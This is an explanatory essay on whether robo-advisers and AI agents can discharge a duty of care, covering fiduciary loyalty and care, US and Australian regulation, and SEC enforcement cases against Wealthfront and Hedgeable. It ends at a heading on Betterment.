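# Can an automated system itself discharge a duty of care to the person it serves?

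## What would it mean for a system to discharge a duty of care?

A duty of care is an obligation to act for another person with the competence, inquiry and attention the role reasonably requires. Doctors owe one to their patients, solicitors to their clients, and investment advisers to the people whose savings they manage. Since about 2010, software has taken on a growing part of this work. Robo-advisers recommend or manage investments by algorithm, with little or no human contact. AI agents, which reached ordinary consumers around 2025, take actions such as buying, paying or negotiating for a user. A customer who once relied on a person's skill and honesty now relies on a program and whoever runs it. Lawyers, regulators and philosophers disagree about what anyone then owes the customer, and about whether the program itself could owe it.

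### Care owed to strangers, care owed to clients

Lawyers also use "duty of care" for the wider, ordinary duty in negligence, which needs no prior relationship. In its best-known case, Mrs Donoghue drank a bottle of ginger beer in a Paisley café and alleged that it had a decomposed snail in it. She had no contract with the manufacturer, but in 1932 the House of Lords decided that he could still owe her a duty. CLEBC's *Donoghue v Stevenson The Immortal Snail 90th Anniversary Conference Papers* (2023) reproduce Lord Atkin's principle that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they can foresee would be likely to injure their neighbour. Judges soon applied the principle to other products. A lecture for the UK Supreme Court's *Donoghue v Stevenson 90th Anniversary Conference* (2022) describes the next case, about a pair of long johns that gave their buyer in Adelaide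 severe dermatitis. 1 Crown Office Row's *Duncan Fairgrieve appears in the Supreme Court for the claimant* (2018) reports a ruling that the police owe the duty too and must avoid causing foreseeable personal injury by a positive act.

A driver owes this ordinary duty to a pedestrian. He must avoid hitting her, but he does not have to know her, advise her or want her to do well.

An investment adviser must do much more for a client. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates advisers, set out its reading of the law in *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). The adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, based on the client's objectives, must seek the best available terms when choosing a broker to carry out trades, and must keep advising and monitoring throughout the relationship. The advice must also be suitable,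 meaning that it fits the client's circumstances and aims, which the adviser must learn through reasonable inquiry. *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, traces the usual content of that inquiry to a rule that the SEC proposed in 1994 and later abandoned. In the inquiry, the adviser asks about the client's finances, investment experience and objectives, and keeps the answers up to date.

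Goldberg (2019) argues in *The Fiduciary Duty of Care* that the care fiduciaries owe is, with some important exceptions, less demanding than care in ordinary negligence, and that courts enforce it less vigorously. A professional's duty of care is therefore not simply a stricter version of the driver's. But a fiduciary who breaches the duty can be liable even if the client suffered no injury, whereas a driver who looks away from the road and hits nobody is not. The adviser's position is fuller than the driver's mainly because it involves positive work and comes with a second duty.

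### Loyalty

That second duty is loyalty, an obligation to serve another's interests within the role and not to let one's own interests or a third party's displace them. An estate agent who secretly sells a client's house to his own brother at a low price breaks this duty. A fiduciary is someone entrusted with power or discretion over another's affairs, who therefore owes that person both loyalty and care. The standard example is a trustee, such as an uncle who looks after money a grandmother left to a child. The money is in his name and he decides where to invest it, but he may not use it for himself.

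Many people give useful advice without owing any loyalty to the person they advise. In *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025), a UK Supreme Court case about car finance, counsel for the lenders gave the example of a wine waiter who recommends a bottle as the perfect match for the fish. He influences the choice, perhaps sincerely, but nobody supposes that he has put the restaurant's interests aside. The car dealers in the case had arranged loans for their customers while taking commission from the lenders, and had told the customers little or nothing about the commission. The court held that the dealers were not fiduciaries, because they were visibly pursuing a sale and had never undertaken to put the customers' interests before their own.

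The court based its reasoning on that undertaking. A fiduciary duty arises when someone consciously takes on responsibility for another person's property or affairs and knows, or ought to know, that the other person will expect loyalty. The test is objective, so a person may be bound without ever having thought about loyalty. But neither the customer's trust nor their dependence is enough. On this view, a user's confidence in a program would not make anybody a fiduciary unless somebody had taken on that responsibility.

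A customer who was owed no duty of loyalty could still have a remedy. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), one buyer, Mr Johnson, recovered the commission under consumer credit legislation because his relationship with the lender was unfair. The commission was 55% of the total he was paying for credit, and the paperwork gave the false impression that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders on his behalf.

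### How the two come apart

Suppose a friend offers to sell your old car while you are abroad. She wants no payment and would be delighted to get you a good price. But she does not check what similar cars sell for, and she sells yours for £4,000 when three dealers in town would have paid £6,000. She was careless, even though her loyalty to you is not in doubt.

Suppose a skilled adviser spends a week studying a client's circumstances and narrows the choice to two funds, either of which would suit her well. One pays him a commission and costs her half a percentage point more each year, or £250 on £50,000. He picks that fund without telling her about the commission. A reviewer who asked only whether he had made proper inquiries and chosen a suitable fund would find nothing wrong. But the commission creates a conflict of interest, because the adviser, or whoever stands behind him, gains from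 a choice that may be worse for the client. Under the SEC's interpretation of American law, the adviser must either eliminate such conflicts or disclose them fully and fairly, so that the client can give informed consent.

The US Supreme Court considered a purer version in 1963, in the case that established the American adviser's fiduciary duty. *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* recounts that an adviser bought shares, recommended them to clients, and sold his own holding after the price rose. Even if he honestly believed the advice was sound, that was no defence. The clients were entitled to know that he stood to gain, and to judge the advice in that light.

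The remedies also differ. In English law, a fiduciary who takes a secret £1,000 commission must hand over the £1,000, even if the client lost nothing. The usual remedy for carelessness is compensation, which starts from what the client lost. This is one reason legal systems differ in how they classify a professional's duty of care. Bruner's *Is the Corporate Director's Duty of Care a "Fiduciary" Duty?* (2013) compares the duties of company directors and finds that American lawyers call both care and loyalty "fiduciary", while the UK, Australia and Canada generally keep the word for loyalty. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, but excludes only that duty when it makes directors' duties enforceable as fiduciary duties. The American usage extends well beyond company law. *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (2014), from the Harvard Law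 School Forum on Corporate Governance, finds general duties of loyalty and care in all fiduciary relationships.

Bruner thinks that using one label for the duties of care and loyalty has done some harm by encouraging courts to treat an honest mistake like a betrayal. Someone who manages another person's savings owes both duties, whatever they are called, and evidence that one has been met is not evidence about the other.

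### Owing, doing and answering

To discharge a duty is to satisfy it, so that the duty-holder, the person or organisation that owes the duty, owes nothing more under it. Someone other than the duty-holder can do this. For example, a woman who pays her brother's gas bill performs his obligation, meaning that she does what it requires. This discharges the debt, although her brother was the duty-holder.

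A duty of care requires reasonable conduct but does not guarantee a result, so a surgeon can discharge it even if the patient dies. In a continuing relationship, the duty also continues. A portfolio that suited a client in March may be wrong for her after a divorce in June, so an adviser who has agreed to monitor it cannot rely on his work in March to show that he has met his duty in June.

Someone who asks whether an automated system can discharge a duty of care may be asking any of three questions. Can the system itself hold the duty? Can its conduct satisfy a duty that a firm or a person holds? Can it be answerable for a breach, which means having to explain the failure, put it right and bear the sanction?

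The owner of an office block owes the people who ride in its lift reasonable care for their safety. The lift does much of what that care requires from minute to minute: its doors reopen when they touch an arm, its brake holds, and it stops level with the floor. But nobody thinks the lift itself owes its passengers anything. If a door crushes a passenger's hand, she sues the owner or the maintenance contractor and asks to see the inspection records. The lift also provides only part of the required care, since somebody has to notice a worn brake and take the lift out of service.

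By contrast, the answer to all three questions is yes for a nurse who checks a dose before giving it. She owes the patient care in her own right, so the check performs her own duty as well as the hospital's. If she gets it wrong, she can tell an inquiry what she did and why, a court can find her liable, and her professional regulator can strike her off. The hospital, as her employer, will probably pay the damages.

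A company can owe duties and pay for breaches of them, yet it can check a dose or stop a lift only through people and machines. Being able to do the work is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for owing the duty. A test showing that a program gives excellent advice would not establish who has a duty to give it, and a statute making the program liable would not improve the advice.

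Much of the technical literature is about systems that perform a duty someone else holds. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) uses the term "Fiduciary AI" for a system that upholds fiduciary duties owed by its operator. Under its procedure, designers decide what the system is for and whom it serves, work out what is in those people's best interests, and then build the system to meet the duties of loyalty and care. The people or company operating the system still hold those duties. Whether a system with no intentions of its own could ever hold them instead is a separate dispute.

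### How a robo-adviser works

A robo-adviser starts with a questionnaire. The client gives her age, household situation, income, savings, financial goals and tolerance for risk, usually by ticking boxes on a website or in an app. The software typically turns her answers into a risk score and puts her money into the model portfolio, a ready-made mix of investments, that matches the score. *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* notes that this method cannot produce fully tailored advice, so the services rely mostly on diversification and on exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of securities that trade like a single share and here track broad market indices. Robo-advisers are cheap to run, and in the mid-2010s they typically charged about 0.25% of the portfolio a year, against 1% to 3% for a human adviser.

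After that, the software monitors the portfolio. Suppose a client invests $10,000 and scores 6 out of 10, which means 60% shares and 40% bonds. Over the next year her shares rise by 30% and her bonds do not move, so she holds $7,800 in shares and $4,000 in bonds. Shares now make up 66% of her portfolio, which is more risk than her answers indicated she should take. If the firm has set a tolerance of five percentage points, the program sells $720 of shares and buys bonds with the proceeds to restore the 60/40 split. Human advisers mostly rebalance at fixed intervals, because they cannot watch every account all day. Some robo-advisers also sell investments that have fallen and replace them with similar ones, so that the client can use the loss to reduce tax.

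The firm's staff make the important choices beforehand. They write the questions, decide how much each answer counts and pick the funds. Care depends heavily on the questions, because a system with no information about debts will recommend shares to someone who ought to be paying off a credit card. A firm can fill the portfolios with products that earn it more, and the algorithm will carry out that preference, so loyalty depends heavily on the choice of funds. Some services also provide access to a person. Vanguard's, launched in 2015, added human advice by telephone or video.

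### How an AI agent differs

The AI agents now coming into use are built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model produces its output piece by piece from those predictions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes what developers add to turn such a model into an agent. Planning methods break a large task into smaller ones. Memory, often an external database, keeps information that later steps will need. Tools connect the model to other software, such as a search engine, a spreadsheet or a payment service. The model generates a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model as new text. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

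Engineers call some automated systems "agents", but in law an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. Calling a product an agent does not create that relationship.

Suppose a man inherits £40,000 and asks an AI agent what he should do with it and whether the agent could set it up. A robo-adviser has nowhere for him to enter that question, but an AI agent can accept it as written, and the conversation may turn to any subject. He may mention a loan, a sick parent or a brother-in-law with a business idea, and the agent may or may not ask about the loan. The agent can also consider uses for the money that a robo-adviser can't, because a robo-adviser deals only with what it can put into a portfolio. The best choice could be a pension contribution, a new boiler or doing nothing for six months. If he has connected his bank account, the agent can open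 accounts, move money and sign him up for services run by other companies. Some agents can pass parts of the job to other agents.

Instructions to an agent leave a great deal unsaid. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without saying whether it may use any platform or when it should come back and ask. Clients have always had this difficulty with human professionals. Benthall and Shekman give it as one justification for fiduciary duties, because no client can write down in advance everything an expert should do, and the law imposes duties of loyalty and care to cover the rest.

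An agent's output is also harder to predict than a robo-adviser's. A robo-adviser with ten questions and four possible answers to each can receive 1,048,576 different sets of answers. A computer can run through all of them before the first client signs up, and staff can look for recommendations that make no sense. Conversations with an agent can't be listed in this way. Language models commonly choose among likely continuations partly at random, so the same request can lead to different advice each time. A small change of wording can also change what an agent does. Usually one organisation, the developer, builds the model and another, the deployer, offers it to users as a service, though one company can do both. A deployer may have written the instructions and chosen the tools without having trained the model, and so may know less about how its product will behave than a robo-adviser's staff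 know about theirs.

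## Did regulators accept that a robo-adviser can meet a fiduciary standard?

American regulators accepted that a robo-adviser can meet a fiduciary standard, in the sense that a firm can owe a client loyalty and care and use software to provide them. In February 2017 the staff of the SEC wrote that robo-advisers have the same fiduciary obligations as other registered advisers, and suggested ways of meeting them. A year earlier, regulators in Massachusetts had doubted that a fully automated service could meet the standard. The two disagreed mostly about how much an adviser must know about a client before recommending anything, and whether a dozen questions on a website can supply that information.

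### Where the American duty comes from

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 is the main federal law on investment advice. As Megan Ji recounts in *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?*, Congress passed it after weeks of hard negotiation over a companion law on investment companies, and against strong opposition from advisers. The Act did little more than require advisers to register and disclose information about themselves, and prohibit fraud. Section 206 prohibits any scheme to defraud a client, and any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit".

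The Supreme Court read a fiduciary duty into section 206 in 1963, in the case of the adviser who recommended shares and then sold his own. His conduct was not fraud at common law, but the Court held that Congress had meant something broader, because it wanted unsophisticated clients to be able to trust their advisers. An adviser must therefore act with the utmost good faith, disclose all material facts and take reasonable care not to mislead. Ji points out that the Court did not call this an "investment adviser fiduciary duty" at the time. In 1979, however, it stated that section 206 establishes federal fiduciary standards, and judges and the SEC have treated the point as settled since.

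Regulators have been much less clear about what the duty of care requires. There is no single list of an adviser's obligations. The SEC has developed them through court cases, staff letters and enforcement actions, and the minor cases usually end in settlements that add little to the law. Advisers need no federal qualification. The SEC has rarely brought cases over unsuitable advice, and only in severe instances, such as when an adviser recommended risky mortgages to retirees. Critics who thought robo-advisers fell below the fiduciary standard of care therefore had to explain which standard they meant.

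### Fein and Massachusetts

In 2015 the US Department of Labor praised robo-advisers as a cheap source of retirement advice without conflicts of interest. In *Robo-Advisors* (2015), Melanie Fein, a banking and securities lawyer, set out to show that the praise was mistaken. She read the user agreements and disclosure brochures of three leading firms, which she called A, B and C. She prepared the paper for Federated Investors, a traditional asset manager with an obvious interest in its conclusion.

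Fein concluded that the firms did not give personal advice, did not act in their clients' best interests and did not meet a high standard of care. Firm B's agreement made the client responsible for determining that the investments were in her best interests. Its plan would ignore assets outside the account unless the firm specifically asked about them. Its staff made only limited, occasional reviews of individual accounts. One firm required clients to read and sign a 140-page online document, and Fein doubted that many did so. Firm A offered a single consultation with a financial planner, but only to customers with at least $500,000.

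The agreements are good evidence of what the firms tried to disclaim, but weaker evidence for Fein's further claim that the firms did not acknowledge being fiduciaries. One clause in B's agreement excludes liability for losses unless the firm caused them by "breaching its fiduciary duty", and C's agreement has a similar exception. That wording makes sense only if the firm has such a duty.

Fein also measured the firms against the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law for trustees that most states have adopted. It requires a trustee to consider factors such as the beneficiary's other resources, tax position and need for income. Ji objects that no court decision or SEC release has extended this law to investment advisers, whose duties differ from a trustee's. If Ji is right, the three firms' failure to meet the Act's standard does not show that they breached their duties as advisers.

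In an April 2016 policy statement, the Massachusetts Securities Division, which regulates the smaller advisers that register with the state, said that fully automated advisers, as then structured, "may be inherently unable" to carry out a state-registered adviser's fiduciary obligations. Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a law firm's collection of documents on digital advice, reprints the statement. Automated advisers typically did not ask about assets held elsewhere, left clients to report changes in their circumstances, and did not verify clients' answers. Because nobody met the client, the firm might not notice that she was losing her mental capacity or did not understand her finances well enough to answer its questions. The Division's enforcement staff had asked some firms whether they considered a client's total financial picture when advising, and the firms replied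 that they did not, because they did not provide "financial planning".

The Division left open the possibility of changing its position, promising to judge each application on its own facts. In a footnote, it accepted that the law does not prevent an internet-based adviser from complying, and that human contact does not guarantee that an adviser has discharged its duty. The statement also did not apply to SEC-registered firms, which included most of the popular robo-advisers. Advisers managing $100 million or more must register federally, and those that operate only through interactive websites may choose to.

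In July 2016 the Division added a second statement for human advisers who use another firm's robo-adviser to invest their clients' money. These advisers still owed their clients a fiduciary duty after handing over the investing. They had to tell clients if the robo-adviser was available directly for less, and explain what they added for their own fee. If the robo-adviser's funds did not suit a client, the adviser had to tell the client and act accordingly.

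### The reply, and the SEC staff's guidance

In a reply published in October 2016, Jennifer Klass and Eric Perelman, lawyers at Morgan Lewis, argued that the critics had wrongly assumed there was a single standard of care. In agency law, an agent's duties depend on what the two parties agreed. Even trust law, which is stricter, allows the terms of a trust to relax many of the trustee's duties. Traditional advisers often limit their services too. On this view, if a client hires an adviser to manage one account, he is not careless for leaving her pension alone.

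Klass and Perelman also argued that digital advice widens access, citing a finding by the research firm Cerulli Associates that only 8% of advisers would accept a client with less than $100,000. NAPA, a trade body for retirement-plan advisers, summarised the choice the paper described for many people as one between digital advice and no advice. Morgan Lewis reissued the paper in a collection it labelled as attorney advertising, so the paper also had a commercial purpose.

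Opinion within the SEC had varied. Ji quotes Commissioner Kara Stein, who asked in 2015 what a fiduciary duty would "even look like" for a robo-adviser. In March 2016 the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said that assessing a robo-adviser was in many respects the same as assessing a human adviser, because conversations with people can also vary in thoroughness. The staff took the same view the following February, when the SEC's announcement (SEC, 2017) confirmed that robo-advisers, as registered investment advisers, are subject to the Act's fiduciary obligations and added that there may be various ways of meeting them.

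The staff's guidance dealt with disclosure, suitability and compliance. Disclosure matters more when a client never speaks to anyone, because she may have only the on-screen information to rely on. The staff suggested telling her that an algorithm manages her account, what assumptions it is built on, when people might override it, and whether anyone watches individual accounts. A firm might have to explain, for instance, that the program could rebalance her portfolio without regard to market conditions. The staff also suggested presenting the most important points before she signs up, perhaps in pop-up boxes.

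On suitability, the staff suggested that a firm consider whether clients can understand its questions and whether the answers give it enough information to judge what suits them. They also suggested that it consider how to handle contradictory answers. For example, a client might ask for a conservative strategy but want to invest mainly in high-yield bonds, or an elderly client might give a long-term investment horizon. The software could ask the client to reconsider or flag the answers for an employee. Many services let clients choose a riskier portfolio than the recommended one, and the staff suggested that the firm then explain why it thought another portfolio more appropriate.

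Every registered adviser must already have written compliance policies, review them annually and appoint a chief compliance officer. The staff proposed that robo-advisers' policies cover testing the code before and after launch, telling clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios, and supervising any outside company that develops or manages the algorithm.

The staff did not specify how many questions a firm must ask, or which ones. They framed much of the guidance as matters firms "may wish to consider". But they warned firms not to imply that they were providing a comprehensive financial plan if they ignored a client's taxes or debts. In a bulletin published the same day, the SEC's investor education office encouraged investors to check whether a robo-adviser asks about high-interest credit card debt or student loans.

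### The argument from incomplete information

Fein and the Massachusetts Division made much the same argument. They said fiduciary advice must rest on the client's whole financial situation, which a short questionnaire cannot reveal. They concluded that a service that relies on one falls below the fiduciary standard, however well its algorithm works.

The argument has force when a client has debt. Suppose a woman has $10,000 in the bank and owes $10,000 on a credit card at 20% interest. She invests the $10,000 through a robo-adviser. Over the next year she pays $2,000 in interest on the card without reducing the balance. Her well-diversified portfolio returns 6%, or $600, so she loses $1,400 overall. This ignores tax and the robo-adviser's fee, which at 0.25% would be another $25. If she had repaid the card instead, she would have broken even. The portfolio would have to return 20% to match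 the interest she would be certain to save by repaying the card.

Suppose a second client has the same age, income, savings, goals and attitude to risk as the first, but no debt. If the questionnaire does not ask about debt, the two women give identical answers and receive identical portfolios. The portfolio may be an excellent choice for the second client, but the firm cannot tell from its records which of them it is harming. Its staff could test the program on every possible set of answers and find no mistake, and a better algorithm would not help, because the answers do not include debt.

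Fein lists eight typical questions, based on one user's account. They cover matters such as the purpose of the savings, how well the client understands shares and bonds, and how she would react to losing 20%, but none is about her debts.

This supports the claim that advice can be bad because information is missing, but it does not show that a questionnaire has to miss that information. A firm could add two questions, asking how much the client owes and at what rate. The rate matters because someone with a $10,000 student loan at 3% pays only $300 a year in interest and might sensibly invest. A program can easily compare an interest rate with an expected return. Degeling and Hudson (2018), in *Financial Robots as Instruments of Fiduciary Loyalty*, give the example of a service that turns away clients with too much debt and advises them to return when they are debt free. A human adviser who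 relied on Fein's eight questions would miss the credit card just as the software does. The argument is therefore an objection to poor inquiry by anyone, and it applies to automation only where automation causes the poor inquiry.

A robo-adviser's questionnaire can miss facts that matter to the advice. Ji reports the view of Arthur Laby, a law professor at Rutgers, that a customer cannot tell a robo-adviser about "wrinkles" such as an inheritance she expects. A client may not know which facts are relevant, and a form can cover only what its designers thought of. A good human adviser who hears a hesitant answer will ask another question, but the robo-advisers of the time could ask only follow-up questions written in advance, and many had none. Adding questions reduces this problem but does not remove it.

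Critics also doubted that an automated service could look after clients in a crisis, when many people need someone to talk them out of selling. On the morning after the UK voted to leave the European Union in 2016, Betterment, one of the largest independent robo-advisers, suspended trading for about two and a half hours, saying it wanted to protect clients from poor prices and high transaction costs. Betterment's trading team used its own judgement to decide when markets had calmed down enough to resume. But the company did not clearly tell clients about the suspension, and many did not know that their orders would have to wait.

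### How far a contract can narrow the duty

Klass and Perelman reply that fiduciary advice need not always rest on the client's whole situation, an argument Ji develops further. The SEC allows advisers to prepare a one-off plan and disclaim any responsibility for updating it, or to advise on only part of a client's money. A robo-adviser could likewise agree to manage only the $10,000. On this view, the firm invested the woman's money competently, as she hired it to do, and had no duty to consider her credit card.

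Ji adds that even if the law did set a stricter standard, clients could agree to relax it under five conditions, which she takes from Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law. Clients must be capable of making their own decisions, have full information about any conflicts of interest, receive notice of the change and consent to it clearly and specifically. The change must also be fair to them. Ji thinks robo-advisers meet all five conditions "without issue", since clients know that the advice depends on a questionnaire and pay less in return.

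The debt example makes that hard to accept as it stands. The woman knew that the firm would use only her answers, but she probably did not know that the question it left out mattered more than all the others. It is doubtful that she specifically consented to a risk nobody described to her. The bargain is also not obviously fair. A human adviser charging 1% would cost her $100 a year and the robo-adviser costs her $25, so she saves $75 on fees but loses $1,400 on the card. Klass and Perelman could reply that few human advisers would have taken on a client with $10,000. That is a good reason for robo-advisers to exist, but the same cheap service could have asked her about debt.

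Neither side thought a firm could remove the duty altogether. The Massachusetts Division accepted that a contract can narrow the relationship somewhat, but not that it can eliminate its core. Klass and Perelman acknowledged that a trustee must still act in good faith and with some suitable degree of care even where the terms of the trust relax his duties. The SEC's 2019 interpretation likewise allows an adviser and a client to shape their relationship by agreement, with full disclosure and informed consent, but does not allow the client to waive the federal fiduciary duty.

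They differed over whether that minimum includes finding out about the rest of a client's finances. The SEC staff's account of suitability suggests that it includes some of this. An adviser has to determine that its advice suits the client's financial situation, even when the advice is narrow. A firm that manages one account need not write the client a budget or review her life insurance. But a debt at 20% interest bears directly on whether she should be buying shares at all, which is what the firm recommends. A contract can limit the services the firm provides, but it is much harder to see how it could make her debt irrelevant to the advice the firm still gives. This is an inference from the staff's wording, and the staff did not state that every robo-adviser must ask about debt.

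Duffy and Parrish (2021) also distinguish services by breadth. They accept that an automated adviser can give narrow advice but doubt that it can provide comprehensive planning. The woman with the credit card doesn't fit neatly into either category. Although she asked for a narrow service, somebody first had to decide whether that was what she needed.

### Advice about advice in Australia

Degeling and Hudson use the term "advice about advice" for that earlier decision about whether a client should receive investment advice at all, and on what subject. A firm gives such advice whenever its software accepts a client or turns her away, even if the website presents this as a technical check. If the firm offers only exchange-traded funds and its software accepts an indebted client, the firm has implicitly advised her that those funds are a suitable use of her money.

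Australian legislation also provides for robo-advisers. The Corporations Act treats a person who offers personal advice through a computer program as the provider of the advice. That person must act in the client's best interests, and can satisfy this duty by completing a list of steps, including making reasonable inquiries to obtain complete and accurate information. The Australian regulator, ASIC, describes the law as "technology neutral".

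Degeling and Hudson warn that a firm can comply with all these statutory steps and still breach its fiduciary duty. The steps are mostly evidence of care, but in Australia fiduciary duty concerns loyalty. The adviser must avoid any real possibility of a conflict of interest unless the client gives fully informed consent. The steps also apply only to advice about financial products, so they may not apply when software turns a client's wish for "security in retirement" into a recommendation to seek advice on pension saving. A firm that earns more from pension products has a financial interest in that recommendation.

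Getting informed consent online is difficult, partly because of timing. The client receives a general guide to the service at the beginning, before anyone knows which conflicts of interest will affect her, and a specific statement at the end, after the software has already steered her. In one Australian case, a court found it insufficient for a financial adviser selling notes to local councils to disclose that it "may also receive placement fees". Judges also consider how sophisticated the client is. A website with fixed wording can't see whether she has understood a conflict and adjust its explanation, as a human adviser can in person.

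A firm may be able to exclude fiduciary duties by contract before it becomes the client's adviser, but trying to exclude them afterwards may itself be a breach. Degeling and Hudson conclude that firms can't rely on contracting out.

Degeling and Hudson reason by analogy with cases about human advisers. In the leading case, Dr Daly had inherited some money and asked a firm of stockbrokers which shares to buy. An employee told him that it was a bad time to buy and that he should lend the money to the firm in the meantime, since it was as safe as a bank. The firm was in serious financial trouble, and it later became insolvent and could not repay him. Australia's High Court held that the firm had owed him a fiduciary duty because it had presented itself as an investment adviser and undertaken to advise him, and he had relied on it. Degeling and Hudson argue that a robo-advice firm does the same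 things through its website. The analogy is persuasive when the software recommends a particular portfolio, but less so when it rejects a client after four questions.

### Is care or loyalty the bigger problem?

Ji also considers loyalty the more serious concern. Because the SEC treats human advisers leniently on care, she recommends that it worry less about the quality of automated advice and concentrate on conflicts of interest. Some human advisers resist the influence of a commission, but a biased algorithm affects every client who uses it. Robo-advisers also attract younger and less experienced investors, who may have trouble understanding disclosures.

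Her main example is the service that the brokerage Charles Schwab launched in 2015. It charged no advisory fee, but it kept between 7% and 30% of each portfolio in cash at Schwab's own bank, which profited from the deposits. The financial firm Raymond James estimated that clients could be forgoing the equivalent of up to 0.75% a year. Ji proposes that firms disclose such costs to each client as a "shadow commission", which is the return the firm would expect if the algorithm served only the client, minus the return it expects from the algorithm it actually uses. If those were 6% and 5.5%, the shadow commission would be half a percentage point, or $50 a year on $10,000. She rejected a ban on deliberate bias because she expected the large asset managers to close their services in response.

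Her ranking depends on what is enforced under American law, and a ranking by harm to clients could come out differently. At Raymond James's highest estimate, the cash allocation would cost a client $75 a year on $10,000. Failing to ask about debt costs a client with the credit card $1,400. Because the conflict affects every client, the comparison depends on how many have such debts. If every client had invested $10,000, the omission would do more total damage once about one in nineteen was in the woman's position.

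### What still stands in 2026

The Advisers Act and the fiduciary duty that the Supreme Court found in it still govern American robo-advisers in 2026. The 2016 and 2017 documents never had that authority. The SEC staff's 2017 guidance was not a rule, the Commission had neither approved nor disapproved it, and the staff warned that later rules or positions might supersede parts of it. The SEC's announcement of the guidance, last reviewed in November 2022, carries no notice of withdrawal, but that does not show that every suggestion is still current. The 2019 interpretation carries more weight because the Commission itself issued it. The Massachusetts Division's April 2016 statement described services as they were then, and the Division meant it to apply only until regulators had worked out a proper framework for automated advice.

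In a footnote to the guidance, the staff also defined "robo-adviser" as both the registered investment adviser and any automated program that the adviser offers. Only the adviser can register with the SEC, appoint a compliance officer or receive a penalty. Degeling and Hudson separate the two more precisely, treating the robot as the means of communicating the advice and the adviser as a legal entity behind it. When regulators agreed that a robo-adviser could be a fiduciary, they meant that entity, and they did not consider whether its software could owe anyone a duty.

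## What went wrong in the robo-adviser enforcement cases, and who answered for it?

Between 2018 and 2023 the SEC settled with four robo-advisers (Wealthfront, Hedgeable, SoFi Wealth and Betterment) and three subsidiaries of Charles Schwab. In every case a company answered for what went wrong. Programming errors caused some of the harm, but more often the software worked as the firm had built it to, and the firm told clients something different or left something out.

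In each case the SEC relied on section 206 of the Advisers Act. To prove a violation of section 206(2), which bans deceptive practices, the SEC only has to show simple negligence. Section 206(4) and its rules prohibit misleading advertisements and require firms to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations. Some firms also broke section 204, which requires them to keep records, or section 207, which prohibits untrue statements in documents they file with the SEC. The orders call many of these violations wilful, which in this branch of law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew that it was breaking a rule.

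| Respondent | Sections violated, according to the SEC | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgeable (2018) | 204, 206(2), 206(4) | $80,000 |
| Wealthfront Advisers (2018) | 204, 206(2), 206(4), 207 | $250,000 |
| SoFi Wealth (2021) | 206(2), 206(4) | $300,000 |
| Three Schwab subsidiaries (2022) | 206(4); also 206(2) for two of them | $187 million |
| Betterment (2023) | 204, 206(2), 206(4) | $9 million |

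### Wealthfront and the wash sales

The SEC (2018) called its settlements with Wealthfront and Hedgeable, both dated 21 December 2018, its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers. Wealthfront was much larger, with over $11 billion under management. Its case concerned tax-loss harvesting, a service that sells investments at a loss so that the client can pay less tax.

Suppose a client pays $10,000 for a fund that tracks American shares, and its value falls to $9,000. The software sells the fund and immediately puts the $9,000 into a different one that tends to rise and fall with the first. Her money is still in American shares, but she now has a $1,000 loss to set against gains elsewhere. At a tax rate of 20%, that saves her $200 this year. Much of the benefit comes from paying tax later. She paid only $9,000 for the second fund, so if she eventually sells it for $12,000, she will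 owe tax on a gain of $3,000 instead of the $2,000 she would have owed tax on without the switch.

Under the tax rule on wash sales, she cannot use the loss if she buys the same fund, or a substantially identical one, within 30 days of selling it. Suppose that two weeks after the sale, her portfolio has drifted from its target mix and the software rebalances it by buying back the first fund. She loses the $200 tax saving for this year because the automatic rebalancing cancelled the benefit of the automatic sale.

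From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, a white paper on Wealthfront's website stated that the firm monitored all the accounts it managed for each client to avoid any transactions that might trigger a wash sale. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), nobody had programmed the software to do this. Both rebalancing and trades that clients ordered themselves could cause wash sales, and at least 31% of the accounts using the tax-loss harvesting service had some. Wash sales represented only about 2.3% of the losses that Wealthfront harvested from 2014 to 2016, so many clients lost a small part of the benefit, and they could generally use the disallowed losses in a later year.

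Wealthfront's white paper did not match how its software handled wash sales. The program lacked a feature if the white paper described what the software was supposed to do, but the white paper was wrong if the program worked as its designers intended. The SEC charged Wealthfront with making a false statement. It also found that the firm had no written procedure for checking that what it said about wash sales matched what it did. An employee who knew the program could have found the discrepancy by reading one sentence of the white paper.

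The rest of the case had little to do with investment software. Wealthfront republished praise on Twitter from its employees, from its investors and from clients who stood to receive free services, without mentioning their interest. It also paid bloggers about $97,000 for referrals that brought in tens of millions of dollars, without making the disclosures the rules then required.

### Hedgeable's index

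Hedgeable, a small firm with $81 million under management in March 2018, broke the rules in its advertising. On its website and social media, it compared its clients' returns with those of a "Robo-Index" it had created to represent two competitors. It reported that its clients had gained 4.2% a year over 2014 and 2015, while the index had lost 0.53% a year.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018), the return Hedgeable reported for its clients covered 22 accounts in 2014 and 38 in 2015, and left out 1,104 others. Hedgeable had counted only accounts that stayed open and invested for a full calendar year. Clients who stay are likely to be those who have done well, so the figure made the firm's results look better than they were. Hedgeable had no access to its competitors' actual results, and estimated them from the model portfolios it saw on their sign-up pages. It had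 also labelled two-year totals as annual rates, when the annual return on the accounts it counted was about 2.07%.

Hedgeable's compliance officer had not realised that social media posts counted as marketing and so did not review them. The firm was already winding down its advisory business when it agreed to pay an $80,000 penalty.

### Betterment: a slower scan, a hidden limit and two errors

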